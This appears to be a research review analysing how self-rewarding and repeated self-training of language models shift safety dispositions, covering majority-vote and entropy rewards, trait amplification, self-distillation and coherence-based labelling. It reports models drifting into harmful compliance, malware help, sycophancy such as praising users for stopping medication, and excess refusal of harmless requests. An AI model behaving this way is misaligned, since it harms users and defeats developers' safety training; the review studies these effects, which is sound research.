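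Suppose a model complies with a harmful request in 47 of 64 rollouts (73%) and refuses in the other 17. The refusals all end in the same words, while at most 10 of the harmful answers share an ending, so the refusals win the vote with 17 and only they earn a reward. With $\beta=1$, one full round of training cuts compliance to 50%, and three rounds cut it to 12%.

If 18 of the harmful answers share an ending, that ending wins instead. The other 29 harmful answers then get no reward, just like the refusals, so compliance rises only to 82%. Behaviour therefore changes more when the refusals win than when one harmful ending wins.

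The outcome also depends on whether the program compares endings or meanings. Under EMPO's reward, which groups responses by meaning, all 47 harmful answers might form one cluster. Starting from the same 64 rollouts, one full round would have these effects:

| How the program counts agreement | Largest group | Compliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| By ending, with at most 10 harmful answers alike | 17 refusals | 50% |
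| By ending, with 18 harmful answers alike | 18 harmful answers | 82% |
| By meaning, with all harmful answers alike | 47 harmful answers | 82% |

The rule for counting agreement therefore affects which disposition grows. If the most common harmful ending accounts for a tenth of the harmful answers, identical refusals win the vote whenever they make up more than 9% of the rollouts. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at an 82% compliance rate, where about 22% of the harmful answers would have to share an ending for compliance to win. Khattar and colleagues don't report how often endings matched, so vote counting is a plausible but untested explanation of their exceptions.

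They did try a different labelling rule, under which every response without a number got the same empty label. In preliminary runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, this made refusals increase more strongly as the proportion of JailbreakV-28k prompts increased. The pattern did not hold for every model and jailbreak set. The rule also doesn't distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer that contains no numbers, since both get the empty label.

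A filter that gave no reward when the winning label wasn't a number provided more direct evidence that the votes on harmful prompts matter. Qwen2.5-0.5B did not become more likely to refuse when it was trained with this filter on a mixture that included JailbreakV-28k prompts.

If refusals win because they share wording, then how developers teach a model to refuse should matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* finds that safety training on rationales alone makes models less likely to refuse harmless questions that look harmful, while leaving them comparably safe. Refusals that explain the particular problem with a request would probably share fewer endings, so they could lose votes that stock refusals would win.

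### Ordinary instructions and lost mathematical accuracy

Harmless prompts had the opposite effect. When the researchers added 50 ordinary instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset to the math problems, attack success on JailbreakV-28k rose in all five models, by 2 to 16 points. If a system trains on the prompts it receives, filtering out every harmful request would still leave ordinary ones in the training data.

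Khattar and colleagues suggest that training rewards the models for following instructions, which makes them more willing to follow harmful ones. That is plausible, but when every rollout for a prompt complies, the reward can't favour compliance directly, because GRPO's positive and negative weights cancel for anything the rollouts share. Training would have to reinforce some feature that distinguishes the higher-reward responses, such as a more direct style, and that feature would have to make the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers did not test which feature this might be.

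They also found that deliberately composed inputs could make the harmful effect stronger.

Mixing in other prompts also made the models learn less math. Training on math alone had raised every model's accuracy, for example from 24.0% to 37.7% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With jailbreaks in the mixture, accuracy ended 1.5 to 14 points lower than after math-only training, even though the researchers extended these runs to 350 updates so that the models would still see enough math. The Qwen models kept part of their gains, but the Llama models ended below their untrained accuracy in eight of nine runs, sometimes only slightly.

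This loss doesn't seem to come from the models refusing more, although Khattar and colleagues call it a "reasoning tax" and link it to the models becoming safer. Llama-3-8B fell to 0% accuracy when it trained with the tuned jailbreaks, yet attacks on it succeeded about as often as before. Llama-3.2-3B lost 14.6 points when it trained with ordinary instructions, and that training also made it less safe.

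In the training logs, the models seem to collapse into a few stock responses. Llama-3-8B often began its solutions with nearly the same words whatever the problem, and Llama-3.2-1B often called a question a classic problem and answered 0. Shafayat and colleagues saw similar constant answers after long training on math alone. This collapse makes some of the safety gains less certain, because a classifier would probably judge a stock reply about mathematics harmless even if the model had stopped responding to the request. Collapse is a less likely explanation for the fall from 74% to zero in Qwen2.5-0.5B, because that model still reached 13.3% on math, compared with 14.8% after math-only training.

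### Rewarding confidence to strengthen refusals

In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a certainty reward to make models refuse more harmful requests. Their method, SIRL, uses GRPO with negative token entropy as the reward and four responses to each prompt. The prompts come from a safety dataset, but nobody labels the responses as safe or unsafe.

The method relies on the premise that an aligned model is already more confident when it refuses than when it complies. The researchers checked this on 1,000 jailbreak attempts with four instruction-tuned models. The table shows the average entropy of safe and harmful responses. It then shows the defence rate, which is the percentage of jailbreaks that failed, averaged over 20 types of attack.

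| Model | Entropy when safe | Entropy when harmful | Defence rate before | Defence rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 84.3% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 84.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 82.8% | 99.9% |

Math and coding scores stayed about the same or improved slightly. The models were less robust against attacks that adapted to them. Against the strongest of these attacks, the two Qwen models had defence rates between 71% and 89%.

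Shen and colleagues attribute the entropy gap to safety training, in which a model produces refusals so often that it concentrates probability on a few familiar phrases. In their measurements, words used to decline a request or name a risk had the lowest entropy, and words used to signal willingness to help had the highest.

If the entropies are roughly normally distributed, the reported effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen safe response has lower entropy than a randomly chosen harmful one about 76% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 66% of the time in Llama-3.2-3B. Some harmful responses must therefore get a higher reward than the safe ones they are compared with, but refusals got the higher reward often enough for training to work.

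Control runs support the claim that the reward caused the improvement. When the researchers reversed the reward to favour uncertain responses, the defence rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.3% to 72.1%. With random rewards, it was 85.2%. Qwen2.5-3B showed the same pattern.

The method still depends on human choices. The researchers stopped training after 30 updates because further training added little safety and made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests, occasionally including math questions. They also used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. A weight ten times smaller raised the defence rate to 99.7% but lowered the score on a general reasoning benchmark by 5.6 points.

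The excess refusals follow from the reward. A stock refusal has predictable wording, so it can earn a high score whether or not the request is harmful. Khattar and colleagues' vote likewise favoured refusals with familiar wording, and neither reward measures whether refusing is the right response.

### If harmful answers are the more confident ones

The same entropy reward should make a model more harmful if the model is more confident in its harmful answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between safe and harmful responses is 0.684. With $\beta=1$, a gap of that size would double the odds of refusal in one full round, or halve them if it favoured harmful answers.

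Shen and colleagues' explanation of the gap suggests how this could happen. If practising refusals makes them predictable, then fine-tuning a model on many similar harmful answers could make those predictable instead. The researchers tested only aligned models, so their results don't show what would happen to such a model. Even the run with the reversed reward rewarded a safe model for uncertain responses, not an unsafe model for confident ones.

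The nearest test is the self-confidence method in Africa and Mani's study. It slightly raised sycophancy, but it used a single round of imitation rather than reinforcement learning with an entropy reward. Harmful compliance rose across the study's methods, but that rise isn't a test of this case because the models gave almost no harmful help at the start.

No published experiment appears to have used an entropy reward on a model that is more confident when it complies with harmful requests than when it refuses. To run one, researchers could fine-tune a model to comply, confirm that its harmful answers have lower entropy than its refusals, and then apply SIRL unchanged. They would need to compare responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does, because an average across prompts could hide those where the harmful answer has lower entropy.

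## Do dispositions grow, hold or fade over many rounds?

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) implanted traits in language models, then trained each new model on the previous one's outputs. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) In most of their experiments, the trait held steady or faded. It grew reliably only under a form of preference training in which each round started from the previous round's weights.

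### Passing a trait from model to model

The researchers studied seven traits: sycophancy, misalignment (taught with risky financial advice), misanthropy, hopelessness, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, a superstitious optimism they call "lucky", and a mystical, effusive tone they call "bliss". For each trait, they fine-tuned an initial model on a few examples to make a seed model. They then had the seed model answer everyday requests for advice and trained a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers. That copy wrote the training data for the next fresh copy, and so on, so only text passed between generations.

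GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 test prompts for trait strength and coherence, each from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if its trait score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

The results were erratic with small amounts of data. The bliss trait grew when the seed model had trained on 24 lucky examples and each later model on 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. With more data, the trait became steadier but no stronger, staying roughly constant when each model trained on 250 or 1,000 answers. With enough seed examples, it lasted for at least 20 cycles.

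Sampling noise could explain part of this. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 typically differs from 50% by about 9 percentage points, and the next model learns from that sample. In a sample of 1,000, the typical error is 1.6 points.

The researchers repeated some of the runs in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. With the original seed model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats. When they also retrained the seed model, it grew in only one of 170, but this result understates how robust growth is. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the trait score from about 5% to 40%, so a retrained seed model often hardly had the trait, leaving later models little to amplify. With the original seed model, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 repeats, which is unlikely to be chance.

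Another experiment imitated the way AI-written text gets into the web pages that future models train on. Four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters continued neutral opening lines into whole documents, and a fresh copy of each model trained on those documents. The trait being tested (bliss, misalignment or NVIDIA pessimism) grew in 12 of 270 trials, and two of those 12 involved misalignment. For Qwen3-32B, the clearest cases of growth appeared with 30 documents per cycle and disappeared with 50.

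### Preferring the latest model's answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, without a separate reward model. For each pair it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the chosen answer more than the reference model does. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference.

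In Roe and colleagues' version, every chosen answer came from the latest model and every rejected answer from the initial one, with no comparison of their quality. This simulates users who always prefer the newest version of a model.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in this way on four of the traits. When each round continued from the latest weights, the lucky and bliss traits grew under a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. When each round restarted from the initial model instead, traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and they stopped growing after the second round.

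A short calculation shows why carrying the weights over matters so much. Because the origin of an answer decides whether it is chosen, the reward implicit in the training is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{j-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{j-1}$ is the latest model and $\pi_0$ the initial one. An answer earns more the more typical it is of the latest model compared with the initial one. In the general formula for the optimum, this reward gives

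$$\pi_j\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model each round starts from. Suppose the initial model gives a superstitious answer 10% of the time and the seed model 20%. The table shows how often later models would give a superstitious answer if every round reached its optimum.

| Rounds after seeding | Weights carry over, $\beta=1$ | Restart, $\beta=1$ | Weights carry over, $\beta=2$ | Restart, $\beta=2$ |
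|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 36% | 20% | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 74% | 20% | 41% | 12% |
| 3 | 99% | 20% | 63% | 11% |

When the weights carry over, each round adds to the change that earlier rounds made. If each round instead restarts from the original weights, it has to reproduce the whole change, so the trait grows only if the new change is larger than the last.

At the $\beta$ values used in the experiments, 0.025 to 0.4, a full round would overshoot even after a restart. But the main runs made only one pass over 40 to 160 pairs at a low learning rate, and stopping that far short of the optimum has much the same effect as a larger $\beta$. This fits the one exception, since a constant learning rate and more data both make a round stronger. It does not explain why growth stopped after the second round.

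This is the closest training method in the study to a self-referential reward, because two versions of the same model determine the reward without an outside standard. But it rewards difference from the initial model rather than confidence or consistency. An answer that both versions give 90% of the time gets no reward. A trait that appears in 20% of answers would lose a majority vote, but it grows under this method because the initial model showed it less often.

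The two kinds of reward also affect variety differently. Roe and colleagues measured the effective number of plausible next tokens as the lucky trait grew. This number rose at first, whereas a certainty reward would push it down. It fell sharply only in the runs where the text became incoherent.

### Does incoherent text limit the growth?

When a trait grew, the model's text often got worse. The lucky model trained on chat answers ended up writing almost only emojis. Hopeless models repeated apologies, and the misaligned model trained on documents produced short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues call this decline in quality a natural shield, because developers are unlikely to release a model that writes nonsense.

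How well incoherence guards against a growing trait probably depends on the trait. Superstition and mysticism turn into gibberish when taken to extremes, but flattery can stay fluent. In the runs where sycophancy grew, models praised users for stopping their medication or for choosing essential oils over surgery, and the text was repetitive but readable. Under preference training, coherence scores stayed fairly high while a trait grew, although sentences became much shorter. The loops don't measure coherence, so incoherence is a safeguard only if someone checks the text before starting the next round.

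The experiments were small, with short, single-turn prompts and models from two families, so they don't show what happens with the much larger and more varied data of commercial training. Roe and colleagues cite earlier work in which a political bias did grow when GPT-2 was trained repeatedly on its own articles.

### Self-written problems with an outside reward

Other researchers report that safety declines when models generate their own training data. *Your Agent May Misevolve* tested four Absolute Zero models, all built on Qwen2.5. The table shows how often they responded safely to two sets of harmful requests before and after training on their own coding problems. The last column shows how often the two coding models refused to write malware.

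| Starting model | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | Malware requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| 14B base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| 7B coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14B coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The researchers also ran the training themselves for 200 updates on two of the models and tested them every ten updates. Safety declined gradually throughout.

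These models generated their own data, but their reward came from running the code. They had some influence over what they practised, since a proposed problem earned more reward if it was at the right difficulty for the model to learn from. But confidence in a wrong solution earned no reward, so the decline in safety can't be evidence against self-referential rewards in particular.

Ordinary fine-tuning may be enough to explain the Qwen models' decline. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were trained on standard instruction data for fewer than 100 steps, and their refusals of adversarial prompts dropped sharply within the first five steps. Training the Qwen models for as long on coding problems written by people, with solutions checked in the same way, would show how much of the decline comes from having the models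 write their own problems.

### When praise wears away refusals

A newer experiment uses no outside reward. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models to behave without a cue as they would with one. In each round, the same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a request together with a short cue such as "Excellent". The student receives only the request and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The updated model then takes both roles in the next round.

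The main experiments used only 20 harmful requests, and at the start the models refused or otherwise answered safely every time. The researchers then tested the trained models on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of 440 unsafe requests. When the cue was "Excellent" and the teacher wrote the answers, compliance rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen3-14B and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4. When the student wrote the answers, compliance still reached 47% to 57%. The irrelevant cue "I like Owls" had similar effects, but a cue telling the model not to help did not increase compliance.

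The researchers also replaced the fixed cue with simulated users and instructed them to accept refusals and give positive feedback. These users thanked the model for its clear response after early refusals, but Qwen3-14B still ended up complying with up to 64% of the unsafe requests. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the problem was worse in the larger ones.

These figures are for the worst point in training, because the researchers picked the checkpoint with the highest combined harm score on two benchmarks. Harmless requests picked at random did not cause the problem, but it did appear when the researchers used gradients to find the harmless requests most likely to push the model towards a misaligned model's answers. Compliance then reached 83% in Qwen3-14B and 70% in Phi-4. Few developers would choose such requests by accident, but their training data could easily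 include harmful requests, and mixing in random harmless ones did not prevent the decline.

The result also shows that a first measurement can be a poor predictor of what happens over many rounds. When the researchers added "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to a prompt before any training, the models complied with harmful requests no more often than usual, and sometimes less. Compliance rose only with repeated rounds of training.

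### Must an isolated system lose its safety?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much more general claim. They argue that no society of AI agents can keep improving itself, remain isolated from human correction and stay safe. (Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.)

Their argument starts from an ideal distribution of outputs, $\pi^*$, which represents human safety standards. Let $\Theta_t$ be the system's weights after round $t$. In an isolated system, $\pi^*$ can affect the next weights only through the current ones. It then follows from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, that

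$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1})\le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t)$$

The mutual information $I$ is how much someone could learn about the standard by examining the weights. Training in isolation can't increase it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the system's safety must deteriorate.

The inequality doesn't support that conclusion, because having information about a standard is different from following it. Suppose people are equally likely to hold standard A, under which a model should refuse a certain request, or standard B, under which it should help. Developers train a model that follows the actual standard 90% of the time, then isolate it and train it on its own majority votes. With $\beta=1$, a moving reference and enough rollouts that the model's more common answer wins every vote, the model follows the standard 96% of the time after one round and more than 99% after three.

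Before the loop starts, the weights already show which standard people hold, because only a model trained on A refuses 90% of the time. That is one bit of information, and a model that always refuses gives the same bit. The model has become safer, but the inequality still holds because the information has not increased.

The same loop could also make the model less safe, again without changing the information about what people want. If the model had followed the standard only 40% of the time, the votes would have driven that figure towards zero. You could still infer what people want from a model that always does the opposite.

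There is also a formal difficulty, because Wang and colleagues define $\pi^*$ as a single fixed distribution. A quantity with only one possible value has no mutual information with anything, so the mutual information is zero from the start. The inequality is meaningful only if the standard could have been different, as in the example.

It does establish that an isolated system can't learn a human standard that its weights hold no information about, or learn that people have since changed their minds.

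### What finite sampling adds

Wang and colleagues have a further argument that does concern behaviour. A system trains on a limited number of its own outputs, so rare behaviours can be missing from the sample. If a set of outputs $A$ has probability $P_t(A)$, the chance that none of $N$ samples belongs to it is

$$(1-P_t(A))^N\le e^{-N P_t(A)}$$

If a model gives a certain kind of careful reply 0.1% of the time, 37% of samples of 1,000 replies will contain no examples of it. Wang and colleagues assume that a behaviour's expected probability falls when a sample contains neither that behaviour nor anything similar. They infer that rare safe behaviours will die out.

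This mechanism is real, but it also removes unsafe behaviours. If a model is safe 99.9% of the time, its unsafe replies are rare and will often be missing from the replies sampled for training.

It also does not imply that safety falls on average. If a model reproduces the frequencies in its latest training sample, a behaviour with a share of 0.1% will sometimes be missing from the sample and sometimes be over-represented, so its expected share stays at 0.1%. Wang and colleagues' assumption covers only the rounds in which the behaviour is missing.

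Over many rounds, such a loop settles on a single behaviour, and each behaviour's chance of surviving equals its starting share. On a request where the model is safe 90% of the time, nine loops in ten would end up always safe and one always unsafe. Average safety across loops would stay at 90%, but no loop could return to the behaviour it had lost. In a real network, training on related examples can preserve a behaviour that no longer appears in the outputs for one request, and any selection among the outputs would change the odds.

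Wang and colleagues measure safety by the KL divergence of the ideal distribution from the model's, which grows when the model loses variety. A model that refuses every harmful request with the same sentence would therefore count as less safe than one whose refusals are worded as in the ideal distribution. Their theorem has two possible outcomes, a shift towards unsafe outputs or a loss of variety among safe ones, and only the shift is a loss of safety in the ordinary sense. Their headline claim is also stronger than their formal corollary, which is only that isolated systems "typically" deteriorate.

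In their experiments, agents based on Qwen3-8B went through 20 rounds of self-evolution. With reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of responses to jailbreak attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell. The starting score of 3.6 means many attacks already worked before this training. These changes are consistent with their theory, but also with the usual tendency of fine-tuning to make models refuse less.

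### Goal drift and entrenchment

In repeated self-training, goal drift is a gradual change in what a model pursues or prefers as its weights change from round to round. Researchers also use the term for changes within a single task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), for example, gave an agent the goal of maximising profit for 15 steps, then the goal of minimising emissions for ten, and measured whether it switched. The results varied widely between model families. The agent's weights never changed, so the old goal could influence it only through the text it had already seen.

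That kind of drift can also be large. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports that a 480-billion-parameter coding model refused 99.4% of malware requests at first, but only 54.4% when its prompt included strategies distilled from its own earlier work. Deleting those strategies from the prompt would undo the change, whereas drift in the weights carries over into every new conversation.

Goal drift can happen without entrenchment, and entrenchment can happen without goal drift. The models that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained drifted from refusing harmful requests to fulfilling them, so their disposition to refuse became weaker. A model that goes from refusing 90% of the time to refusing every time is more entrenched, in the sense that its disposition is stronger, but it prefers the same thing as before. When bliss grew under preference training, the model drifted away from its original manner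 as the new trait became stronger.

Researchers can detect drift by giving every version of a model the same test, as Roe and colleagues did. Among these studies, a repair attempt in *Your Agent May Misevolve* comes closest to testing whether a disposition has become harder to change. The researchers applied DPO with 1,000 pairs of safety examples to the 7B base model after its self-training. Its safe rate on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering about 70% of the drop that followed self-training. The study had no comparison model for this repair, so the result does not show whether self-training had made the drop harder to reverse.

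### Which conditions favour growth?

The table compares the loops by how they trained the model and where each round started.

| What the model learns to do | Each round starts from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the last model's chat answers | Initial model | Traits mostly held or faded |
| Imitate the last model's documents | Initial model | Traits grew in 12 of 270 trials |
| Imitate its own documents | Latest model | No clear growth |
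| Prefer the latest answers to the initial model's | Initial model | Traits mostly held |
| Prefer the latest answers to the initial model's | Latest model | Bliss and lucky grew strongly, misalignment barely |
| Answer as if it had seen a harmless cue | Latest model | Compliance with harmful requests rose |

Roe and colleagues found that carrying the weights over was not enough by itself to cause clear amplification when a single model kept training on its own documents. It also made little difference to the overall pattern of hopelessness in chat answers.

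Dispositions seem to grow over many rounds only when each round starts from the previous round's weights and training keeps pushing the model in the same direction. Training a model on its own unselected answers provides no such push, because the average update is zero. Selecting answers by score, contrasting them with an older model's answers, or adding a cue makes the training target differ from what the model would otherwise do. If that difference stays in the same direction, the changes add up. This is an inference from several separate experiments, and nobody has varied the push and the starting weights together across all these methods.

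The effect of more data depends on the training method. In imitation, more data makes each copy more faithful, so a trait holds steady instead of jumping up or dying out. In preference training, more data makes each round's push stronger. When weights carried over between rounds, the lucky trait grew in every run that used 80 or more pairs per round.

Starting confidence matters most when it determines the reward, as in majority voting. But the lucky trait could grow under preference training from close to the initial model's level. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 at first answered all 20 harmful training requests safely, but this did not protect their refusals from repeated training with a harmless cue.

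## Can a model's own coherence be sound supervision?

Majority votes and certainty rewards score one prompt at a time, so a model can become more confident in two answers that contradict each other. Coherence methods compare a model's answers to different questions. They are the best evidence for training without human labels, because in several tests they worked as well as training on correct labels.

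### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) in June 2025. It starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. Researchers supply a set of claims to label true or false, such as "this solution to the problem is correct". ICM then looks for the labels with the highest score:

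$$U=\alpha\sum_{i}\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled claims})-I$$

The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each claim $x_i$, a program puts the other labelled claims in the prompt and records the probability that the model gives to the label $y_i$. $I$ counts logical contradictions, such as judging A better than B and also B better than A, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I$.

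There are too many possible labellings of 2,000 claims to try them all, so the program searches step by step. It first labels a few claims at random. At each step, it picks another claim, gives it the label that is most likely under the model given the current labels, repairs any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ drops from 10 to 0.01 during the search. It would keep a change that lowers the score by 5 points 61% of the time at the start and practically never at the end. Accepting some lower scores lets the search escape bad early guesses. When the labels are complete, the program fine-tunes the pretrained model on them.

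One of the original ICM examples has four claims about which behaviour is more harmless. Two compare lying with honesty, in opposite directions, and two do the same for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Only four of the 16 possible ways to label these claims true or false avoid contradiction. Two of those mix honesty with cheating or lying with correct code, and the model predicts such mixtures poorly. The other two each follow a single pattern, with one favouring honesty and correct code and the other favouring lying and cheating. ICM picks the labelling that favours honesty and correct code because of what the pretrained model already associates with the word "harmless".

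### Matching human labels

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after fine-tuning on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples with labels from three sources.

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

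ICM also did much better than human supervision at guessing a blogger's gender from their writing, a task at which language models far outperform people. The method's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on human labels, which can limit a model that is already better at the task than the labellers.

A control experiment suggests why the labels work so well. The researchers made a second set of labels that was equally accurate but had randomly placed errors, and it was less useful to the model as a set of examples. ICM's errors apparently fit the model's own concept of a correct answer. This helps when that concept is good, but it also means the labels teach the model's concept where it differs from the human one.

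In the largest test, ICM used a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies by whether "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". The researchers trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, possibly because the human labels for maths and code were better.

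People still wrote the description of what to look for, and another production reward model evaluated the results. The model being searched stayed fixed, so this was a single pass rather than a loop.

ICM can find a concept only if the concept is salient, meaning that the pretrained model readily uses it to tell the examples apart. In Anthropic's example, someone prefers poems about the sun but gives ICM only unlabelled pairs of poems, and ICM does no better than chance at finding this preference.

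### How high is the bar?

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated which parts of ICM matter. They first gave the models a few examples with random labels. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between accuracy with no examples and accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. Even wrong labels can convey the task and its format, as in majority voting.

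They then added two components of ICM. The model's predictions from one round became the examples for the next, and a program removed contradictions between predictions. Fine-tuning with this simple method closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels, so matching fine-tuning on correct labels is a fairly low bar on these benchmarks.

The match also disappeared with more data. When the researchers increased the number of examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly 10 percentage points. The label-free methods gained less, usually nothing, and in some cases collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within two passes. Keeping one fixed set of labels prevented the collapse, as it did for Shafayat and colleagues' majority votes, but did not match the gains from correct labels. The researchers did not test ICM itself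 at this size.

Another reason TruthfulQA makes these methods look better than they are is that its consistency rule is built from the true labels. The rule requires answers to the same question to share a label whenever their true labels agree, so if the model recognises one of four false answers, the rule labels the other three as false too.

ICM was also hard to reproduce. In Shrivastava and colleagues' run on Alpaca with the original code, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. Someone with true labels could have stopped the run at its peak, but the method's intended users don't have them.

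### When linked answers overturn a confident one

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain why such methods might work at all. They define a policy as one answer to every question in a set. The policy's coherence is

$$\chi(\pi)=\sum_{n}\log_2 P\big(\pi(s_n)\mid \pi(s_1),\dots,\pi(s_{n-1})\big)$$

where $\pi(s_n)$ is the answer to question $s_n$. Each answer earns more if the earlier answers make it likely. If the order of the questions makes no difference, the sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. ICM's score is a close relative in which each label depends on all the others, not only on the earlier ones.

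Negative coherence is also the number of bits needed to write down the policy in a code based on the model. Answers that follow from a common principle take few bits, because the first few answers make the rest predictable. Maximising coherence therefore favours compressible policies.

Suppose a model has to judge three linked statements and gives these probabilities to the possible combinations:

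| 91 is prime | 7 divides 91 | 7 × 13 = 91 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | True | 36% |
| True | False | True | 24% |
| True | False | False | 20% |
| True | True | True | 10% |
| True | True | False | 10% |

When a model judges each claim separately, it answers "true" 64% of the time for "91 is prime", 56% for "7 divides 91" and 70% for "7 × 13 = 91". Its most likely answer is "true" for all three, but the claims can't all be true. Sharpening its answers to each prompt separately makes this inconsistency worse. After three full rounds of majority voting with a moving reference and a KL penalty of 1, the model would answer "true" 97%, 96% and 98% of the time.

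The most coherent policy is the first row, which correctly rejects the claim that 91 is prime. It takes about 1.5 bits, while combining the model's favourite answers to the three statements judged separately takes 3.3. Qiu and colleagues search for coherent policies with Gibbs sampling, which redraws one answer at a time while holding the others fixed. If the second and third statements are fixed as true, the model's probability that 91 is prime falls from 64% to 22%, so redrawing that answer will probably correct the mistake.

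This is still sharpening, but it acts on whole sets of answers. It worked here because the model's most probable set was the right one. Suppose a model instead answered that 91 is prime, that 7 doesn't divide it and that 7 × 13 is some other number. These answers don't contradict each other, so if that set had 40% of the probability, the same search would settle on it.

Qiu and colleagues tested a version of this search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with school maths problems, using examples in the prompt without changing the weights. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. In preliminary runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow range, so the researchers drew half of the new answers from the initial prompt, which they compare to a KL penalty.

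### What the theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem concerns a learner with $N$ labelled examples. The learner picks the policy with the highest accuracy on those examples, minus a penalty that grows with the policy's length in bits under some prior $\mathcal P$ (a probability distribution over policies). Let $\delta$ be the chance that the guarantee fails and let $L=\log_2(1/\delta)$. For any distribution $\mathcal Q$ over policies, the learner's accuracy on all questions is then at least approximately

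$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mathcal Q}[\mathrm{acc}(\pi)]-\sqrt{\frac{2L}{N}}-\sqrt{\frac{2}{NL}}\,\Big(H(\mathcal Q)+\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\,\|\,\mathcal P)\Big)$$

(The paper prints the entropy $H$ with the opposite sign, but expanding the penalty gives the sign shown here. The sign does not affect the choice of prior.) Only the KL term depends on the prior, and it is smallest when the prior matches $\mathcal Q$. If $\mathcal Q$ is the process that generates the true labels, the best prior is the closest available approximation to that process. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest, because it has learned from the largest sample of human data.

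The guarantee is weak in practice because it holds only if $L$ is much larger than the number of bits in the policy. If the true answers take 100 bits, $L$ might have to be 1,000, and the first penalty alone would then make the guarantee meaningless unless the learner has more than 2,000 labels. Qiu and colleagues warn that the method with the best worst-case bound may not be the best on typical problems, and they haven't compared it with other forms of regularisation.

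The theorem also assumes labels that ICM doesn't have. For training on coherence alone, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence under a prior that has already learned from labelled data is equivalent to the labelled procedure, if the number of unlabelled questions is right. They give a heuristic argument for this but say it is unproved.

Accuracy in the theorem means agreement with a fixed target. For arithmetic the target is the truth, but for moral questions it is set by whatever process produced the labels, which could be a survey, a religious code or one company's preferences. A better prior brings the learner closer to the target, but the mathematics doesn't help anyone choose the target.

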